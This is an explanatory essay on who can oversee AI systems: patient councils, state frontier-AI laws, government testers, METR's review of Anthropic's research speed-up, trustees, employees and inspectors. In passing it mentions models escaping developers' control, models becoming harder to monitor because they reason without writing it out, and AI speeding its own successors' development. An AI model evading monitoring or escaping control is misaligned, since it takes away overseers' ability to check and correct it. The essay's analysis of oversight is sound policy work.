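Warehouse pickers with an impossible quota can talk to colleagues in the same building and stop working together. Patients whom a program ranks too low in an emergency room, and borrowers whom a bank turns down on a program's recommendation, can't go on strike and rarely learn who else was wrongly ranked or rejected. Unions and works councils won most of their concessions because employers needed workers' cooperation. A body that represents patients or borrowers has to get its power elsewhere, usually from the law.

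A body overseeing AI that affects the public also has to get its evidence from someone other than the people affected. A patient can't check a triage score, and often the hospital can't either, because the company that built the model keeps the training data and most of the test results.

Time study differed from shop to shop, whereas one AI developer can supply the same model to thousands of hospitals, banks and schools. An agreement at one hospital does not change the model, and the developer can change it for every customer at once. This can also help regulators, because a regulator who gets the developer to correct a fault has corrected it for every customer, which no factory inspector could have done with time study.

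AI can endanger people who never use it. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power company's computers. The developer's employees may not protect the public well against such risks, because they share in the profits and strangers would bear most of the harm. Unions have sacrificed outsiders' interests before, as in the 1960 longshore agreement, which left casual workers out of the fund.

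### A triage program in one hospital

Suppose an emergency department sees 100 patients a day. A nurse assesses each one on arrival, and a program reads her notes and suggests how urgently the patient needs a doctor. The hospital bought the program from a medical software firm, which built it on a large AI developer's general-purpose model. In one arrival out of 500, the program ranks a seriously ill patient too low. Most of the patients ranked too low speak to the nurse through an interpreter.

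At this hospital the mistake happens once every five days. With three shifts a day, the nurses on any one shift would see it about once in two weeks and might blame it on a busy night. If 1,000 hospitals use the program, it makes 200 such mistakes a day, and anyone with the combined records could soon spot the pattern. But perhaps nobody has those records. Each hospital knows what happened to its own patients. The software firm may know what the program suggested at every hospital but not which patients turned out to be gravely ill, and the developer may know neither.

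| Body | What it could see | What it could refuse | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' union | Single mistakes, and what the hospital must disclose for bargaining | Usually nothing, though its members can strike | Staffing, and nurses' right to overrule the program |
| German works council | What the program records about staff | Monitoring, until a conciliation committee rules | How managers use the records |
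| Patients' council | Complaints, and whatever the hospital shows it | Usually nothing | The hospital's policy, by persuasion |
| Health regulator | Test data and reports of harm | Sale of the program, if the law treats it as a medical device | The program, at every hospital |
| Developer | Its training data and its own tests | Medical use of its model | The model, for every customer |

The nurses' union is best placed to notice a single mistake. It would struggle to get results from testing the AI on patients who use interpreters, because the hospital may never have had any. But a contract can also cover information about how a system was developed. TechEquity describes an agreement that gave Spanish unions the right to know who had developed a food-delivery platform's algorithm, what data had trained it and what the impact assessments had found. Strikes are a poor way to apply pressure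 in a hospital, since they hurt patients too, and American law requires hospital unions to give ten days' notice.

Nurses' interests also sometimes differ from patients'. If the program proved more accurate than tired nurses and the hospital planned to employ fewer nurses, the union would have a reason to play down the program's accuracy. Job security weakens that motive. At the American health-care company Kaiser Permanente, unions and managers share decisions on new technology, and workers have job guarantees and retraining. TechEquity credits the arrangement with good results for both sides.

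A works council at a privately owned German hospital could insist that managers not use records of who overruled the program in appraisals. Patients would benefit, because a nurse who expects a bad appraisal for overruling the program will overrule it less often. The council couldn't reject the program simply for ranking patients badly. At most, it could use its consent to monitoring to bargain for changes. Public and church hospitals have staff bodies under separate rules.

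Patients' groups can usually only comment, but Dutch hospitals and care homes must have client councils. Since July 2020, these institutions have needed the council's consent for some decisions, including general policy on the quality and safety of care, and an outside committee can rule on disputes. The councils are the closest equivalent to a works council for patients and residents. Their members would know better than engineers what it is like to describe chest pain through an interpreter, but they would still need the software firm's records to show that an AI program had handled such a conversation badly.

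The health regulator is the only outside body that could get the program corrected or withdrawn at all 1,000 hospitals. But in the United States, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from the Food and Drug Administration's rules if the clinicians can check the basis of the advice themselves. The agency would also review the triage program but not the general model it runs on, which the developer might update for reasons unrelated to medicine. The regulator would probably find the mistakes only if it could make hospitals and the software firm pool their records, and if nurses could report odd rankings to it without asking a manager first.

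### State laws on the largest developers

Three American states have passed laws on the companies that build the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison, finds that all three share the same core template. The laws apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, and they put the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

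The triage mistakes would fall outside all three laws. The laws deal with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without supervision, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A program that harmed several hundred patients one at a time would not meet this definition. Patients and borrowers harmed individually would have to seek protection elsewhere.

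Large developers must write, follow and publish a safety framework, according to the summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53*. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Illinois shortens this to 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury. It also requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). These summaries matter because companies use their strongest models internally before selling them.

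Only Illinois requires outside audits, which must take place every year from January 1, 2028. A committee draft of California's bill would have required audits from 2030, to give what the California State Assembly analysis called a "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The final law left them out. In Illinois, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to a guide by the technology vendor Carahsoft. The auditor must also get unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

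The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework. An arbitrator in an American factory also ruled only on whether the company had kept to the contract, but the union had helped write that contract, whereas a developer writes its framework alone. Illinois requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, reviews before release and protection against model theft, but a company that promises little on each will find the audit easier to pass than one that promises a lot.

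The penalties are modest. In New York and Illinois, a first violation costs up to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and later ones up to $3 million. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law, so people harmed by a model can't sue under it. None of the three states can refuse to let a developer release a model.

State laws have a wider effect than they appear to, because developers sell the same models all over the country. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard. Congress could replace it with a weaker one. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own only if the federal standard requires audits at least as strict, but Congress could still override the Illinois law entirely.

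### Government testers and outside evaluators

The British government set up its AI Security Institute, originally the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. Its researchers can test models themselves, sometimes before release, which takes expertise that most regulators lack. But it has no legal power to demand a model or block its sale, and it sees what developers agree to show it. Its job is also getting harder. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reported that recent models increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning, which testers had come to rely on.

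METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has had the closest look inside a developer so far. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave it what the company calls employee-like access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staff. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

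The question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, since a company whose models help build their successors could advance too quickly for anyone to check. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report stated this less confidently, and that METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. Most of the METR team concluded that on well-specified tasks the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

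In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than on what it had observed. METR may have influenced that decision, but it had no power to require it.

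Readers can't check much of this and have to trust METR, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, and Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the cuts made the work harder to check. Robert Hoxie, by contrast, published all seventeen of his objections to time study, and any reader with access to a factory could test them.

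That trust seems well placed, since METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and could disclose the redactions. But the arrangement depended on Anthropic, which could decline individual requests and presumably decide not to repeat it. In a similar arrangement for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let evaluators use their most capable internal models, and the redactions mattered much less.

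Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. These conditions are sensible, but few organizations meet them, and demand for evaluators is about to rise. On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies later agreed that each would hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for its safety controls by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

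A legislature can get more information from a company than an evaluator the company invites in. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Wilson's House committee summoned Taylor under the same power. Congress could hear the evidence in a closed session, which would largely address the worry that disclosure would help rivals. Its members would also need a group like METR to advise them on what to ask.

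### Trustees and employees

Some developers have tried to build oversight into their own companies. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock and who elect a majority of the board. On paper this is far more power than German worker directors have. But Fortune reported in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, that a single share held through a company of its seven founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The trust's power has no end date, though the company can amend it under certain conditions. Neither employees nor people outside the company, such as patients, can vote the trustees out.

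The hardest test of such a structure came at OpenAI, whose nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it on November 17, 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The employees had more power than the board that was supposed to oversee the company, and they used it to support Altman. Many of them also held stakes that would have lost value if the company had collapsed.

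Employees have pressed for restraint too. In April 2018, more than 3,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. In June, Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. The Pentagon continued the program with other contractors, and the weapons pledge constrained Google for less than seven years, until the company dropped it in February 2025.

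In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. A few weeks earlier, the press had revealed that OpenAI had used its exit papers to threaten people with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms. California's law now protects employees who work on safety if they report serious dangers, and lets them sue over retaliation. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to the directors. New York's law does not protect whistleblowers.

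Union drives are at an earlier stage. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 of Google DeepMind's staff in London had sought to join the Communication Workers Union, partly over sales of AI to the military. A union of AI researchers would start with information and expertise that the molders' union lacked. Its members are also hard to replace, though that may change. Anthropic's staff told METR of early signs that AI was doing some parts of model training more independently, and a strike would do less harm to a company that needs fewer researchers.

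| Body | Information | Say before introduction | Expertise | Power to stop | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Frameworks, incident reports, some risk summaries | None | Outside auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Fines only | All developers above the size limits |
| UK AI Security Institute | What companies agree to show | Tests some models before release | Strong | None | Companies that agree |
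| METR at Anthropic | Deep, but the company could refuse requests | None | Strong | None | One company for eleven weeks |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Mainly through the board | Through the directors it elects | Depends on the trustees | Indirect, by replacing directors | One company |
| Developers' employees | Detailed, at least within their own teams | Informal | Strong | A threat to leave, with no legal right | Wherever enough of them agree |

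### The case for inspectors

Many people who worry about dangerous models would rather have inspectors than representatives, citing aviation and nuclear power. An aircraft maker must show that a new design meets the regulator's standards before an airline can fly passengers in it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and they can go where they like. METR's team at Anthropic resembled these inspectors in some ways, but a plant's owner can't refuse an inspector's request or black out findings for commercial reasons before the regulator sees them.

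Inspectors can also halt dangerous operations. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, and the American grounding lasted 20 months. Because inspectors act for people who will never visit the plant, this model suits dangers that fall on everyone.

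Critics reply that AI has no equivalent of a radiation limit. Engineers can calculate the load that a wing must bear, but researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is too dangerous to release. This is a serious difficulty for any rule that would license models by their abilities, but much less of a problem for ordinary checks. An inspector can find out whether a developer ran the tests it promised, guarded the model against theft and reported its incidents, just as people could see that the operators at Peach Bottom were asleep without knowing nuclear physics. A standard already exists for the triage program, since a regulator can compare the program's mistakes with those of experienced nurses.

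The 737 MAX also shows how oversight can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and a House committee concluded in 2020 that the company had kept important information from the agency. Inspectors who depend on the industry for data and future jobs may come to see things its way. Rotating them between sites helps, and so does getting information directly from workers, so inspection and worker voice support each other. Since 1976, American pilots, mechanics and controllers have been able to report safety problems to a confidential system run by NASA rather than by their employers or the aviation regulator. A similar system could let nurses report problems with triage programs and researchers report problems with unreleased models.

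### The case for seats and consent

Supporters of worker seats argue that inspectors arrive late and check only what the rules cover, while the people who use a system every day notice its faults first. TechEquity thinks workers' participation is effective only if it starts when managers first define the problem, continues after the system goes into use, and is backed by technical training, protection from reprisals and a legal duty. It warns that participation without these conditions can become "participation washing", in which workers approve a system they had no real chance to change. The European research on codetermination suggests the same caution about giving workers a minority of seats on a developer's board. Giving them a right to refuse consent on a few named subjects would probably achieve more.

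The legal scholars Yiyang Mei and Michael Broyde make a stronger version of the argument for citizens. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that software which allocates welfare, judges immigration claims or controls access to housing exercises public power, so the people subject to it must authorize it. Mei and Broyde draw on early modern Protestant political thought, in which authority belonged to many communities that governed together. In their scheme, a tenant council or a tribal government could accept or reject an algorithmic tool within its own domain, and a local government could turn down federal money that came with one. Individuals could refuse a system that imposed moral assumptions on them, and they would not first have to prove that it had harmed them.

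Most people on a tenant council can't evaluate an algorithm. Most members of a German works council can't either, so the law lets them bring in an expert at the employer's expense, and a housing authority could be required to pay for one in the same way. A harder problem is that a community's representatives may refuse something that many of its members would want. A patients' council might reject a good triage program because its members dislike machines, and some patients would wait too long for a doctor as a result. Dutch law, much like German law, lets an outside committee overrule an unreasonable refusal.

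A committee can give or refuse consent on behalf of an identifiable group, such as the tenants of a building or the patients of a hospital. But a model that might help someone make a weapon affects everybody, and no such committee could refuse it on everyone's behalf. That decision belongs to elected governments, which could give citizens without a stake in the industry some seats on the body that advises them.

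### Delay and rivals

Opponents of outside vetoes have a strong argument that delay can do harm. Suppose the triage program catches one gravely ill patient a week at each hospital whom the nurses would have missed. If 1,000 hospitals have to wait six months for permission to use it, about 26,000 such patients will be missed. The regulator is more likely to be blamed for approving a program that goes wrong than for those missed patients, so it has a reason to move too slowly. Nuclear power is the usual example. The United States approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, and critics blame regulation for much of the cost of building them, although demand for electricity had also slowed and several projects were badly run.

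The best reply is to limit the wait and learn something during it. Employers at East Coast ports get an answer on most new technology after about 150 days, or an arbitrator decides. If 20 of the 1,000 hospitals tried the flawed program for three months, it would make about 360 mistakes, probably enough to show that patients with interpreters fared worse. The other 980 hospitals would carry on as before. The same trial of a good program would delay its benefits at those hospitals by three months. But a regulator can't know beforehand whether a program is good or flawed, and a flawed one would miss patients on the same scale as a good one would find them.

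The other argument is about rivals, above all China. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the White House's terms for the six companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On this view, a country that makes its developers wait for permission will end up using models that others built, with no say over them. But a rule about what hospitals may buy applies to a Chinese triage program as much as to an American one, so it gives foreign firms no advantage. Gathering information also causes little delay. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic during a period when, by its own estimate, the company was improving its models at about twice the old rate.

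The argument is much stronger against a power to halt research, because a government can stop only the developers within its reach. Brinsa writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. But a developer that slows down alone is like the employer who kept his piece rates while his competitors cut theirs. A national law would protect it from domestic rivals, but protecting it from foreign ones would take an agreement between governments and a way to check that each side was keeping to it.
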